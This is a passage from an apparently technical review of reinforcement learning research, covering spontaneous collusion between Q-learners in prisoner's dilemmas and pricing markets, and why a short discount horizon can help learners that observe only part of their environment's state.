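Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link between the two learners' estimates spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently and aren't programmed to coordinate, but each learner's reward depends on both learners' moves, so their estimates rise and fall together.

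The learners cooperate because they update the values of their actions at unequal speeds, and equalizing the speeds ends the cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a broad class of learners that update every action's value equally fast end up avoiding any action that always earns less than another. One way to equalize the speeds is to tell Iris after each round what her other action would have earned against Jerry's move. She would then see that cooperating earns 1 less than defecting every time.

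### The pseudo-equilibrium

With a small α and identical estimates, the repeated switching settles into a balance in which both actions have the same value y. Let τ be the share of time in which both learners rank cooperation first. For γ = 0, the balance requires

τ(1 − ε/2)[(1 − ε/2)b − c − y] + (1 − τ)(ε/2)[(ε/2)b − c − y] = 0

τ(ε/2)[(1 − ε/2)b − y] + (1 − τ)(1 − ε/2)[(ε/2)b − y] = 0.

The first line is the average change in the value of cooperation, and the second is the average change in the value of defection. Each term multiplies the share of time spent in one phase, the frequency of the action in that phase, and the gap between its average reward and y. The two equations have a solution only if

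ε ≤ 1 − √(c/b).

Geng and colleagues call this balance a pseudo-equilibrium and give the threshold in this form. Banchio and Mantegazza derive the same threshold for an investment game equivalent to a donation game. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. At ε = 0.1, the equations give y = 2.8, and the learners rank cooperation first 98% of the time. That share falls to 90% at ε = 0.3 and 50% at the threshold. Above the threshold, exploration updates the neglected action's value too often for it to stay outdated for long, and only mutual defection remains.

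Mutual defection is also stable below the threshold, so the outcome depends on the starting values. Geng and colleagues find that learners always reach the pseudo-equilibrium if their starting values are optimistic enough.

The assumption of identical estimates is strong. When Banchio and Mantegazza drop it, the equations produce chaotic paths for various settings, but these paths stay around a similar balance.

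### What γ does without memory

In these equations, a positive γ rescales y but doesn't change the threshold or the share of time spent cooperating. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this prediction in simulations with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. However, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation in games where c was at least a quarter of b.

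Even for learners without memory, a high γ can make wrong estimates last longer in two ways. First, when a learner keeps playing an action, each round removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining error in that action's estimate. At α = 0.05, this is about 5% for γ = 0.01 but only 0.05% for γ = 0.99. Second, when the learner tries a poor action by accident, the target for that action's estimate includes γ times the value of the learner's best action, which can make the poor action look better than it is.

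This also explains how γ can matter for stateless learners even though Moriyama's fully myopic learners cooperated in 73% of rounds. With R = 99, the game they played is equivalent to a donation game in which a cooperator gives up about 1% of what the other player gains. Defecting gains so little that even a myopic learner takes a long time to learn to prefer it.

### Whether cooperation survives rare exploration

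Xu and Zhao prove that, for ε-greedy learners with a fixed α, the long-run share of time spent in mutual defection approaches one as the exploration rate ε approaches zero. The pseudo-equilibrium equations predict nearly the opposite, that rarer exploration increases cooperation.

The proof depends on how many accidents must happen at once to move play from one outcome to another. Leaving mutual defection takes two accidents in the same round, but a series of single accidents can lead from any cooperative outcome to mutual defection. Making ε ten times smaller makes single accidents ten times rarer and simultaneous ones a hundred times rarer.

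Banchio and Mantegazza hold ε fixed and let α shrink toward zero, so many accidents average out and the players' estimates stay equal. Xu and Zhao instead shrink ε toward zero with α fixed, so accidents come one at a time and the estimates drift apart. Once the estimates are far enough apart, the players stop switching together.

Simulations with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.00001 support Xu and Zhao. The equations predict cooperation for almost any c below b, but cooperation appeared in the simulations only when c was at most about a quarter of b at α = 0.05, or about a ninth of b at α = 0.005. At α = 0.005, the learners eventually reached mutual defection even when c was 7% of b.

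Cooperation can take a very long time to disappear. The simulations at α = 0.05 lasted a billion rounds, or about 32 years at one decision per second, and games where players give up little by cooperating still showed cooperation in the last fifth of those rounds.

The exploration rule can change even the long-run result. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) studies learners such as stateless Q-learners in the limit where they explore their options sufficiently and then stop experimenting. A closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect. The results also cover pairs of learners that experiment in different ways. Xu and Zhao report that Dolgopolov's learners have γ = 0 and end up defecting under ε-greedy exploration, but that mutual cooperation can survive under softmax exploration for some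 payoffs.

The difference arises because a softmax learner rarely tries an action it values much less than its favourite. With b = 4, c = 1 and γ = 0 again, and an intensity of choice β of 10, two defectors with correct estimates value defection at 0 and cooperation at −1. Each cooperates by accident about once in 22,000 rounds, and both do so in the same round about once in 500 million. If two cooperators value cooperation at 3 and still value defection at 0 from an earlier spell of mutual defection, each defects by accident only about once in 10 trillion rounds, so the outdated estimate is almost never corrected. One accident closes only a fraction α of the gap between a learner's estimate and the payoff it receives, so the number of accidents needed to change its behaviour depends on both α and the payoffs.

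### Firms that change prices at different times

Spontaneous coupling also requires the players to return to cooperation at nearly the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, examine what happens if they cannot. Two firms sell competing products, and their Q-learning algorithms change prices at random times. Whenever one firm changes its price, the other does so at the same moment with probability q, so all changes are simultaneous at q = 1 and the firms act independently at q = 0. At each change, an algorithm updates the value of its previous price using the average profit earned since setting that price.

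Stateless algorithms colluded when q was high but not when it was low. When moves are staggered, the first player to cooperate again is exploited until the other player's next move and may stop cooperating before then.

Collusion depended less on timing when algorithms conditioned on the competitor's current price, and it still occurred when q was low. Algorithms that conditioned only on the competitor's average price since their own last price change colluded only when q was high.

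Conjeaud and colleagues doubt that firms often change prices simultaneously. Many firms reprice when their stock or website traffic changes, which need not happen at the same time for different firms. But regulation can force simultaneous changes. Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to change their prices at the same time once a day, and several studies link this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices more transparent without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. The contrast fits the simulations, but it is weak evidence for spontaneous coupling, because a fixed daily schedule also makes it easier for human managers to follow one another's prices.

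### A learning error or a market risk

Geng and colleagues attribute stateless cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defection remains the better action throughout. Others call it "spurious" collusion. The evidence for this diagnosis is strong, because cooperation disappears if learners explore more, update all actions equally fast or act at different times. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Abada and Lambin make a related criticism of pricing studies in which learners have memory, arguing that apparent punishment strategies may also be artefacts of exploration that fades too early.

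A better algorithm would not necessarily end such cooperation quickly. In the example with b = 4 and c = 1, two coupled learners each earn about 2.8 per round. A competitor that always defected would earn 4 at first, but the stateless learner would soon defect too, leaving the competitor with about 0.2 per round. To gain in the long run, a competitor would have to account for the learner's reaction. Some more advanced algorithms seem to do this. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Abada and others in which such algorithms earned more than Q-learners without colluding.

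Even if the cooperation is an error, it harms customers, who still pay the higher price. It may also be harder to police. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that spontaneous coupling can keep prices high without any scheme of reward and punishment, so an investigator looking for retaliation against price cuts would find none. Other learning methods besides Q-learning can also produce such prices. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, firms that estimate demand as if they had no competitors also tend to charge more than the competitive price. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) studies two fully myopic firms that instead fit simple models of how the competitor's price responds to their own.

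The claim that companies use learners this simple is the weakest part of the case for a real risk. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) cites research in which bandit algorithms, which learn the value of each price from experience much as a stateless learner does, substantially increased sellers' profits. That gives sellers a reason to adopt them, but it does not show how many have done so, how much their algorithms explore or how often competitors change prices at the same time. If regulators did find such algorithms in a market, the simulations suggest that adding random delays to price changes would be a fairly easy remedy. The delays should work best against stateless algorithms and much less well against those that have access to a competitor's current price.

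## Why a short horizon can help a learner that cannot see the full state

Even when nobody else is learning, a learner can form wrong expectations because it may not see everything that matters, a condition called partial observability. A robot may have crude sensors, and a fishing fleet does not know exactly how many fish are left. Barfuss and Mann found that a learner with a crude view of its surroundings could earn more with a low discount factor γ than with a high one. Studying a single learner gives the clearest test of this claim, because the rules of its environment stay the same while it learns.

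### How one observation blends several states

Suppose a robot can sense only whether it is in a hall or a corridor. Half of its episodes start in a corridor where moving forward gives a reward of 10. The other half start in the hall, where the robot can either take a reward of 1 or enter a second corridor, in which moving forward gives no reward. An episode ends when the robot takes the reward in the hall or moves forward in a corridor. The two corridors look the same, so the robot keeps one value estimate for both.

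In the hall, the robot should always take the reward of 1. But temporal-difference learning estimates the value of entering the second corridor as γ times the estimate for "corridor" (leaving out the factor 1 − γ, which does not affect the ranking). As long as the robot never enters, every corridor it sees gives a reward of 10, so entering looks worth 9 at γ = 0.9. Once it always enters, half the corridors it sees give 10 and half give 0, and entering still looks worth 4.5. More experience does not correct this mistake. A robot with γ = 0.05 values entering at 0.5 at most, so it takes the 1. Its average reward is 5.5 per episode, compared with 5 for the robot with γ = 0.9.

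The myopic robot does better only because the forecast it ignores is wrong. If moving forward in the second corridor gave a reward of 3, entering would be the better choice, but the myopic robot would still take the reward of 1.

Barfuss and Mann give a general formula for this blending. When a learner observes o, the probability that the true state is s is

B(o, s) = O(s, o) P(s) / Σ O(s′, o) P(s′),

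where O(s, o) is the probability that state s produces observation o, P(s) is the share of time the environment spends in s, and the sum runs over all states s′. The learner doesn't calculate these probabilities. It treats each observation as if it were a state, and averaging its experience weights the hidden states by B. The shares P(s) depend on the learner's own behaviour, so even a lone learner has a moving target. In the example, the average reward in corridors fell from 10 to 5 because the robot itself began to enter the worse one.

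A high γ carries such errors back through many steps. Suppose the robot has to cross a row of clearly visible rooms to reach the second corridor, which it overvalues by 5. Ten steps before the corridor, the error is 1.7 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.0005 at γ = 0.4. If forecasts are wrong at every step, the errors also add up. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves that one-step errors of at most e can make Q-values wrong by up to e/(1 − γ). That limit is 1.7e at γ = 0.4 and 100e at γ = 0.99.

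### A robot that feels only the walls beside it

Barfuss and Mann tested the effect of γ in a small grid with 11 patches. The learner can move north, south, east or west, and stays put if it hits a wall. Entering the upper right patch gives a reward of 1, and entering the patch below it gives a reward of −1. Entering either patch also sends the learner to one of the other nine at random. All other moves give no reward.

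A fully observant learner could tell all 11 patches apart, while a partially observant learner sensed only whether there was a wall to its east and west, which gave it six different observations. Barfuss and Mann started each kind of learner from 15 random policies with α = 0.01, and used the deterministic limit, in which each update averages over infinitely many steps.

The fully observant learner quickly found the best policy with γ = 0.99 and β′ = 50, but earned less with γ = 0.4 and β′ = 20. The partially observant learner did better with the second pair of settings. Its rewards were about a tenth of the fully observant learner's, so the second pair recovered only a small part of what it lost by not seeing its position.

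The deterministic limit gives the learner the equivalent of unlimited experience, so sampling noise cannot explain this result. The learner's forecasts were wrong only because each observation covered several patches.

### Separating foresight from randomness

The two pairs of settings differ in exploration as well as in γ. Barfuss and Mann set the intensity of choice to β = β′/(1 − γ), which is 5,000 for the first pair and 33 for the second. A given difference between two normalised Q-values therefore affected the farsighted learner's choices 150 times as strongly as the shortsighted learner's.

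Randomness is useful in its own right when states look alike. With full observation, some deterministic policy is always optimal. In the grid, however, a patch with no wall to its east or west may be next to the goal, where the learner should go east, or in the bottom row, where going east leads to a corner below the penalty. A learner that always goes east from such patches and west from the corner moves back and forth forever, while one that sometimes picks another direction eventually gets out.

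Barfuss and Mann also tried many combinations of γ and β′. A learner that observed the full state reached the best reward whenever both were high enough, so an engineer could tune them almost independently. When the learner observed only part of the state, too high a γ (too much foresight) or too high a β′ (too little randomness) could lower the reward, and the best results required a specific combination of fairly low values.

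This grid of settings supports a separate role for γ but does not fully isolate it. Even at a constant β′, raising γ makes the learner choose less randomly between actions that lead to lasting differences in reward, so some of the harm that Barfuss and Mann attribute to foresight may come from too little randomness. An ε-greedy learner would provide a cleaner test.

A simpler experiment shows how much exploration can matter when γ stays the same. The environment has a left and a right state, and the learner earns 1 for moving to the other state and −1 for staying. It misreads the current state with a fixed probability. Barfuss and Mann kept γ at 0.9 and compared two intensities of choice.

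| Probability of misreading the state | Average reward at β′ = 40 | Average reward at β′ = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1, after about 18 updates | 1, after 3 updates |
| 49% | 0.013, after about 600 updates | 0.02, after at most 250 updates |
| 50% | 0, after about 580 updates | About −1, in an endless cycle |

At 50%, the observation contains no information, so a memoryless policy can do no better than choose at random. The less exploratory learner instead chose "left" almost every time, got stuck in the left state and then switched to "right", where the same thing happened. It earned 1 whenever it switched, but a single reward does not affect an average over infinitely many steps. The cycle therefore arises partly from the deterministic limit, and Barfuss and Mann suggest re-examining the case with learners that update more often.

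At 49%, by contrast, the less exploratory learner did better and learned faster. More randomness is therefore not always better when observations are poor.

### How one remembered step changes the best settings

Memory can replace some of the missing information. In the two-state task, Barfuss and Mann let the learner with β′ = 400 base its choice on its last action as well as its current observation. It learned within two updates to alternate between left and right and earned the maximum reward of 1, even though its observations were useless.

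In the navigation task, letting the partially observant learner remember either its last action or its previous observation halved the gap between its best reward and the fully observant learner's. Remembering the action worked slightly better.

The best settings also moved towards those of the fully observant learner, but the change depended on the type of memory. The learner that remembered its last action did best with a high γ and a fair amount of exploration. The one that remembered its previous observation did best with less exploration, and a wide range of γ worked. A low γ therefore mainly helped the learner without memory. The best γ depends on what the learner remembers as well as on whether some states are hidden.

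Learning became much slower for settings near the edge of the high-reward region, but only when the learners had memory. An engineer who stops training early could mistake these settings for bad ones. Barfuss and Mann suggest using the slowdown as a signal that better settings are close by.

### Coarse views that imitate patience

In another experiment by Barfuss and Mann, hiding information made a learner behave as if its γ were higher. The learner harvested a resource, such as a fish stock, that regrew after each harvest. It could take nothing, a small amount, or 1.5 times that amount. The reward equalled the harvest, or a tenth of it if the stock was at its lowest level before or after the harvest. Taking more always gave a larger immediate reward, so γ determined how much restraint was worthwhile.

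The stock had six to nine levels, depending on the version of the task. Barfuss and Mann grouped neighbouring levels into single observations in every possible way, which gives 32 views for six levels and 256 for nine. For each view, they ran the learning process from 100 random starting policies with γ = 0.9.

Most coarse views lowered the reward, but a few of intermediate detail raised it by around 1% compared with full observation. Most also made learning around 10% faster. The views with the fastest learning all merged the two lowest stock levels and kept them separate from the third. Barfuss and Mann found no clear pattern among the views with the highest rewards.

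To interpret the gains, they calculated the average reward of two ideal policies. The table compares each with the reward the fully observant learner earned.

| Stock levels | Best policy for γ = 0.9 | Best policy for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.5% | +25% |
| 7 | +1.3% | +1.3% |
| 8 | 0% | +1.9% |
| 9 | +0.3% | +2.4% |

With eight levels, the fully observant learner earned as much as the best policy for its own γ, but a more patient policy would have earned 1.9% more. When a learner with a coarse view earned more than the fully observant one, the coarse view had therefore moved its behaviour towards greater patience. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows that a rational decision-maker cannot gain from having less information. Barfuss and Mann's result does not contradict this, because the theorem does not cover the policies a learning process arrives at.

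This evidence for coarse views is weaker than it looks, because the successful views were the best of many and the comparison held the fully observant learner's γ at 0.9. Raising γ would have been a more direct way to make that learner patient, and in most versions the table leaves room for a larger gain than the coarse views achieved.

### The Blackwell discount factor

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) offer a general theory of when a short horizon is enough. Their theory builds on another of Blackwell's results, that every decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. This threshold is called the Blackwell discount factor, γ_Bw.

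Suppose a learner can choose between earning 1 at every step and earning nothing for one step, then 2 at every later step. On the normalised scale, the first option is worth 1 and the second 2γ, so the second is better whenever γ is above 0.5. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.5, and a learner with γ = 0.6 makes the same choice as one with γ = 0.999. If the learner had to wait three steps for the higher reward, the second option would be worth 2γ³ and the Blackwell discount factor would be 0.79.

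Lefebvre and Durand consider a learner that estimates a model of its environment from data, then works out the best policy for that model with some γ below γ_Bw. They split the possible loss into two parts:

- The bias is the loss from planning with γ instead of γ_Bw, even if the model is perfect.
- The variance is the additional loss from planning with an estimated model instead of the true one.

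Raising γ to γ_Bw removes the bias. Raising it further has no benefit, but errors in the model can still do harm.

Their limit on the bias depends on two features of the environment. The action variation δ measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0, if actions have no influence, to 2, if two actions never lead to the same state. The value variation κ is the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy for γ. The bias is at most

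(δ/2) κ (γ_Bw − γ) / [(1 − γ_Bw)(1 − γ_Bw(1 − δ/2))].

Lefebvre and Durand tighten this bound by measuring δ only in states where the policies for γ and γ_Bw differ. Jiang, Singh and Tewari introduced the basic measures in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

If δ is 0, the learner's actions cannot affect its future, so it may as well maximise immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions have no effect on later ones. If κ is 0, all states are equally good, so it does not matter which one comes next. With γ_Bw = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the bound falls from 3.6 to 2.1 when δ falls from 1 to 0.2, and halving κ halves the bound.

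### Why hidden states make foresight less valuable

Hiding states tends to reduce both δ and κ. In the corridor example, a robot that sees the full state would value one corridor at 10 and the other at 0. A robot that cannot tell them apart values both at the average, 5. Similarly, if two actions lead to different states that look the same, the learner cannot see that its choice made a difference.

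Lefebvre and Durand prove that δ is never larger for a learner that sees only part of the state than in the underlying environment. For κ, they show that differences in value shrink if the learner's policy still works well in the true states, but may grow if hiding states makes the policy much worse. They acknowledge that their bound on κ is often loose.

The theorem also assumes that the learner's summary of the past contains everything its full history could reveal about the current state. A single observation rarely contains that much. The robot could identify the second corridor by remembering that it had just left the hall, so a robot without this memory violates the assumption.

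A smaller bias means that a short horizon costs less. For it to be better than a long one, it must also reduce the variance, and the new bound does not establish this by itself. One of the terms in the variance bound is

ε̂ (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_Bw),

where ε̂ is the loss from the estimated model, judged at the shorter horizon. The fraction grows as γ falls. A short horizon therefore makes this term smaller only if ε̂ falls even faster. This is plausible, because an earlier bound by Jiang and colleagues contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², but how much ε̂ falls in practice depends on the environment and the data.

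### Ten thousand random problems

Lefebvre and Durand measured how hiding states affects the Blackwell discount factor in 10,000 random decision problems. Each problem had ten states and two actions, and each action could lead to three next states. They made six versions of each problem, with 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations, where each observation covered one or more states. For each version, they lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the best policy changed.

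As the number of observations fell, the Blackwell discount factors tended to fall, and the loss from using too low a γ became smaller. With only one possible observation, γ = 0 was always enough. The learner sees the same thing next whatever it does, so the future adds the same amount to the value of both actions, as it does for a stateless learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

For a blind learner in these problems, however, γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 lead to the same policy, so the result shows that foresight is useless here but not that it is harmful.

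Lefebvre and Durand also simplified the problem by giving equal weight to all states behind an observation, whereas a real learner's behaviour determines how often it visits each one. For example, if all stock levels are weighted equally, a large harvest may earn the most on average for a harvester that cannot see the stock. But a harvester that always takes a large amount soon depletes the stock, and could earn more over time with small harvests. Equal weighting leaves out this effect, so γ = 0 can be optimal in the simplified problem without being a good choice in the real environment.

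### Balancing a pole with noisy sensors

Lefebvre and Durand's second experiment used CartPole, a standard test in which a learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or 500 steps have passed. They trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and added random noise to the measurements of position, speed and angle. They trained ten networks for each combination of five γ values (0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98) and three noise levels, then tested each of the 150 networks from 100 new starting positions.

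| Standard deviation of the noise | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The highest γ earned the most |
| 0.1 | A shorter horizon could do better than the longest |
| 1 | No value of γ allowed the networks to learn the task |

The middle row supports the claim, at least for one task and one algorithm. The explanation is less certain. Lefebvre and Durand attribute the advantage of shorter horizons to lower bias, but they did not measure bias and variance separately in this experiment, and their theorems cover only problems with finitely many states. They also kept PPO's other settings at values recommended for the standard task, which uses γ = 0.98. Retuning them for noisy sensors might have helped the farsighted networks.

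CartPole also shows why a short horizon doesn't always help. Every step gives a reward of 1 whichever way the learner pushes, so a learner with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer either action. It needs to look far enough ahead to connect a push with a later fall.

### The older argument from scarce data

Researchers first lowered γ to cope with unreliable forecasts in settings where learners had too little data. Jiang and colleagues studied learners that estimate a model from limited experience and then plan as if it were correct. They evaluated every policy with the same high discount factor but let the learner plan with a lower one.

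They argue that a low γ prevents overfitting, where a learner fits accidental patterns in its data. At γ = 0, the best policy depends only on immediate rewards, so if these are known, poor estimates of which state comes next cannot mislead the learner. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on those estimates. With ten states and two actions, the number of candidates rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, if the rewards meet some mild conditions. More candidates give the learner more chances to choose one that only looks good in its data.

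Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. They gave the learner data from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each and judged its policies with a discount factor of 0.99. Planning with an intermediate γ gave the smallest loss, and the best γ rose with more data. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests policies on data held back from the learner, came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) reports that a learner with better prior knowledge of its environment can also plan further ahead.

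Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to temporal-difference learning. They prove that a learner with discount factor γ behaves exactly like one with a higher discount factor γ_e after three changes:

- The learning rate is multiplied by γ/γ_e.
- Rewards are multiplied by γ_e/γ.
- Large value estimates incur a penalty of (γ_e − γ)/(2γ) times their square.

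Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as keeping it at 0.99 while reducing the learning rate by 9%, increasing rewards by 10% and adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared value estimate. At γ = 0.5, that factor rises to 0.49. The penalty pulls estimates closer together, so accidental differences between them have less influence.

In small grid problems, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered all states about equally, and when the environment moved slowly between parts of its state space. An ordinary penalty on large parameters worked about as well. When they trained neural networks to control simulated robots, values of γ around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values were generally better with less experience.

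This argument cannot explain Barfuss and Mann's navigation result. Errors from scarce data shrink as the learner gains experience, so the best γ rises, but errors from blending hidden states remain however much data the learner collects. Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer with showing in 2009 that a short horizon can also help when approximation makes a model inaccurate, which is closer to the problem of hidden states. Amit and colleagues cite later studies of similar effects under partial observability by Chen and others (2018) and François-Lavet and others (2019). Lefebvre and Durand's main addition is to relate the loss from a short horizon to δ and κ.

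### When a lower γ does harm

Lowering γ gives distant rewards less weight, but it also has the same effect as planning with a different model. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) prove that a planner gets the same policy if it keeps the original γ and instead changes the model so that, at every step, there is a fixed probability that the next state comes from a distribution that is the same for all states and actions. If γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, this probability is about 9%.

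Lowering the discount factor γ makes a learner plan as if its actions had less influence, much as hiding states from it does. This may do little harm if the learner can't see what its actions change, but a lot if it can.

Rathnam and colleagues also show that the adjustment is strongest where the learner has the most data and needs it least. In the example with 0.9 and 0.99, it has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. A learner that has tried an action 20 times in some state gets 2 imaginary observations, and one that has tried it 2,000 times gets 200. Good statistical practice is instead to rely more on the data as they accumulate.

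They compared this method with adding the same number of imaginary observations for every state and action. The second method produced clearly better policies in two of three test environments and similar ones in the third. One of the two was River Swim, in which a learner can drift left towards a small reward or swim right against a current towards a large one. The two actions have very different effects there, so pretending that they sometimes lead to the same place is especially misleading. Results were better still with a model that included the knowledge that one action usually moves the learner left and the other right.

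Rathnam and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts each state and action separately according to the available data. In a simulation of cancer treatment, it came close to the best result without tuning, whereas a badly chosen γ led to much larger losses. The result is relevant to medicine, mobile health and education, where they report that researchers commonly use a low or zero γ when data are scarce. But the versions for learners without a model performed poorly, so the method is not yet a substitute for lowering γ in ordinary Q-learning.

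### An objection from average reward

If a task continues indefinitely, γ does not affect which memoryless policy is best by a natural standard. Suppose a learner follows a fixed policy, and take the average of its normalised values over all observations, weighted by how often each occurs. The expected reward at any future step is then simply the long-run average reward r̄. The weighted average value is

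(1 − γ)(r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …) = r̄,

whatever γ is. This extends to observations the result that Barfuss and colleagues proved for fully visible situations, and it follows directly from Barfuss and Mann's equations. A designer who ranked all memoryless policies by this average would choose the same one at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.99.

The discount factor can therefore matter only by changing how the learner searches for a policy. A temporal-difference learner compares actions separately for each observation rather than comparing whole policies, and its forecasts average over hidden states. One policy can be best in every state at once if the learner observes the full state, but when states are hidden, a change that looks good at one observation may lower the value of another. The farsighted robot made such a change when it entered the second corridor, halving the average reward in corridors.

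Other ways of searching for a policy might remove the need for a short horizon. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proposed a framework that allows random policies and assigns values to distributions over states rather than individual states. Another option is to reconstruct the hidden state from memory, but *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (Williams and Singh) describes such methods as notoriously resource-intensive.

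Learners can also remain farsighted while relying less on the estimate for the next observation. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Q-learning often performs poorly with hidden states, while Loch and Singh found that Sarsa(λ) often performs very well, even without memory. Sarsa(λ) passes each temporal-difference error back to several earlier actions. A higher λ makes it rely more on the rewards that followed an action and less on intermediate estimates. At λ = 1, the robot in the hall would learn that entering the second corridor earns nothing, even with γ = 0.9.

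However, the same paper cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases efficiently. A low γ may therefore remain a useful shortcut for simple learners, even though it does not address the cause of their errors.

### Matching the horizon to the forecast

Experiments with planning algorithms provide related evidence, although they vary the planner's depth (the number of steps it looks ahead) rather than γ. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner on RockSample, a partially observable task in which a rover decides which rocks to collect. The planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. The rocks were equally hidden in every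 case, so the number of simulations must account for the change in the best depth.

*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a planner that uses a learned model of its environment. Looking 6 to 14 steps ahead worked best in all four tasks. At 20 steps, rewards in three of them were 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's standard depth, because prediction errors had accumulated.

A single horizon for the whole environment is a compromise if some forecasts are much more reliable than others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the horizon vary from state to state. The learner estimates how much error its model accumulates around each state and plans less far ahead where the error is large. It learned considerably more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. Lefebvre and Durand likewise suggest discount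 factors that differ between states, since a few states alone can make the Blackwell discount factor of a whole problem very high. The robot in the hall, for instance, could shorten its horizon only for corridors, where its forecast is unreliable, and keep a long horizon everywhere else.

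## What limited observation does when several learners interact

The robot in the hall earned more with a low γ because it could not tell two corridors apart. Learners in games who see little may also do better with a low γ, but that is a different claim from saying that learners cooperate more when they see less. An experiment in which seeing less increases cooperation does not show that a low γ helps such learners unless the experimenter also varies γ, and few experimenters have done so.

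### Two learners unsure which game they are in

Barfuss and Mann studied two learners that face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability, in every round. Each learner conditions only on a signal about which game it is facing. The signal is wrong with probability ν, the noise level, and contains no information at ν = 0.5. Barfuss and Mann ran the deterministic limit from 100 random starting policies at each noise level, with α = 0.01 and β′ = 50.

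With a perfect signal, the learners always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperated in the stag hunt. A little noise lowered their rewards because they sometimes mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and defected. Above a critical noise level, however, cooperating regardless of the signal became stable and gave each learner an average reward of 5. Defecting regardless of the signal was also stable and gave 0, so the outcome still depended on the starting policies.

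The following payoffs, chosen for illustration, show how noise can have this effect.

| A player's reward | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Only this player defects | 6 | 2 |
| Only this player cooperates | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

If the other player always cooperates, defecting gains 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and loses 3 in the stag hunt. After a signal for the prisoner's dilemma, the game is actually a stag hunt with probability ν. Cooperating is then better if 3ν > 1 − ν, or ν > 0.25. Two players that follow accurate signals earn 2.5 on average. At ν = 0.2, following the signals earns them about 2.2, while at ν = 0.3 they can sustain full cooperation and earn 5.

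Mutual cooperation is harder to reach than to maintain. If both players still follow their signals at ν = 0.3, a player that starts cooperating whichever signal it receives lowers its own reward, because the other player usually defects in the prisoner's dilemma and sometimes defects in the stag hunt. Barfuss and Mann likewise found a small range of noise levels at which average rewards of 0, about 2 and 5 were all stable. Learning was slowest around the transition.

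The discount factor did not affect this result. The next game is random and does not depend on what the learners do, so expected future rewards add the same amount to the value of both actions. With β′ fixed, γ cancels out of the learning equation. Barfuss and Mann set γ to 0.5 and note that its value is irrelevant. Their experiment supports the claim that limited observation can help cooperation, but it cannot test whether myopia helps.

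The benefit also depends on which games the noise makes hard to tell apart. The learners cooperated because they could no longer tell when defection was better, and because the stag hunt made cooperation better on average. If both games had been prisoner's dilemmas, defection would have been better after any signal.

### When only one learner is uninformed

Barfuss and Mann then gave one learner a perfect signal and added noise only to the other's. At low noise levels, only the poorly informed learner's reward fell. At high noise levels, the poorly informed learner cooperated after both signals, while the informed learner defected in every prisoner's dilemma and earned a reward of more than 5.

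The illustrative payoffs follow the same pattern. If one player sees the game perfectly and the other sees nothing, the informed player earns 6 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 in the stag hunt, an average of 5.5. The uninformed player earns −1 and 5, an average of 2. It still does better by cooperating, because defecting in both games would earn it only 1.

Suppose each player could choose whether to look at the game before playing.

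| | Other does not look | Other looks |
|---|---|---|
| Do not look | 5, 5 | 2, 5.5 |
| Look | 5.5, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Choosing whether to look is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Both players do better if neither looks, but each gains by looking, whatever the other does. Shared ignorance would therefore not last among players that can easily get information. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority might have to regulate the flow of information, or that the environment itself would have to make it unavailable.

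### Blurred roles in a zero-sum game

Limited observation can also affect stability. Barfuss and Mann returned to the two-state matching pennies game, in which player 1's moves determine when the players swap the roles of keeper and kicker, and made the players unsure which role they had. They set α = 0.005, β′ = 200 and γ = 0.9.

| Noise level | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unstable play, with rewards circling around an even score |
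| 0.25 | Still unstable, with smaller swings in reward |
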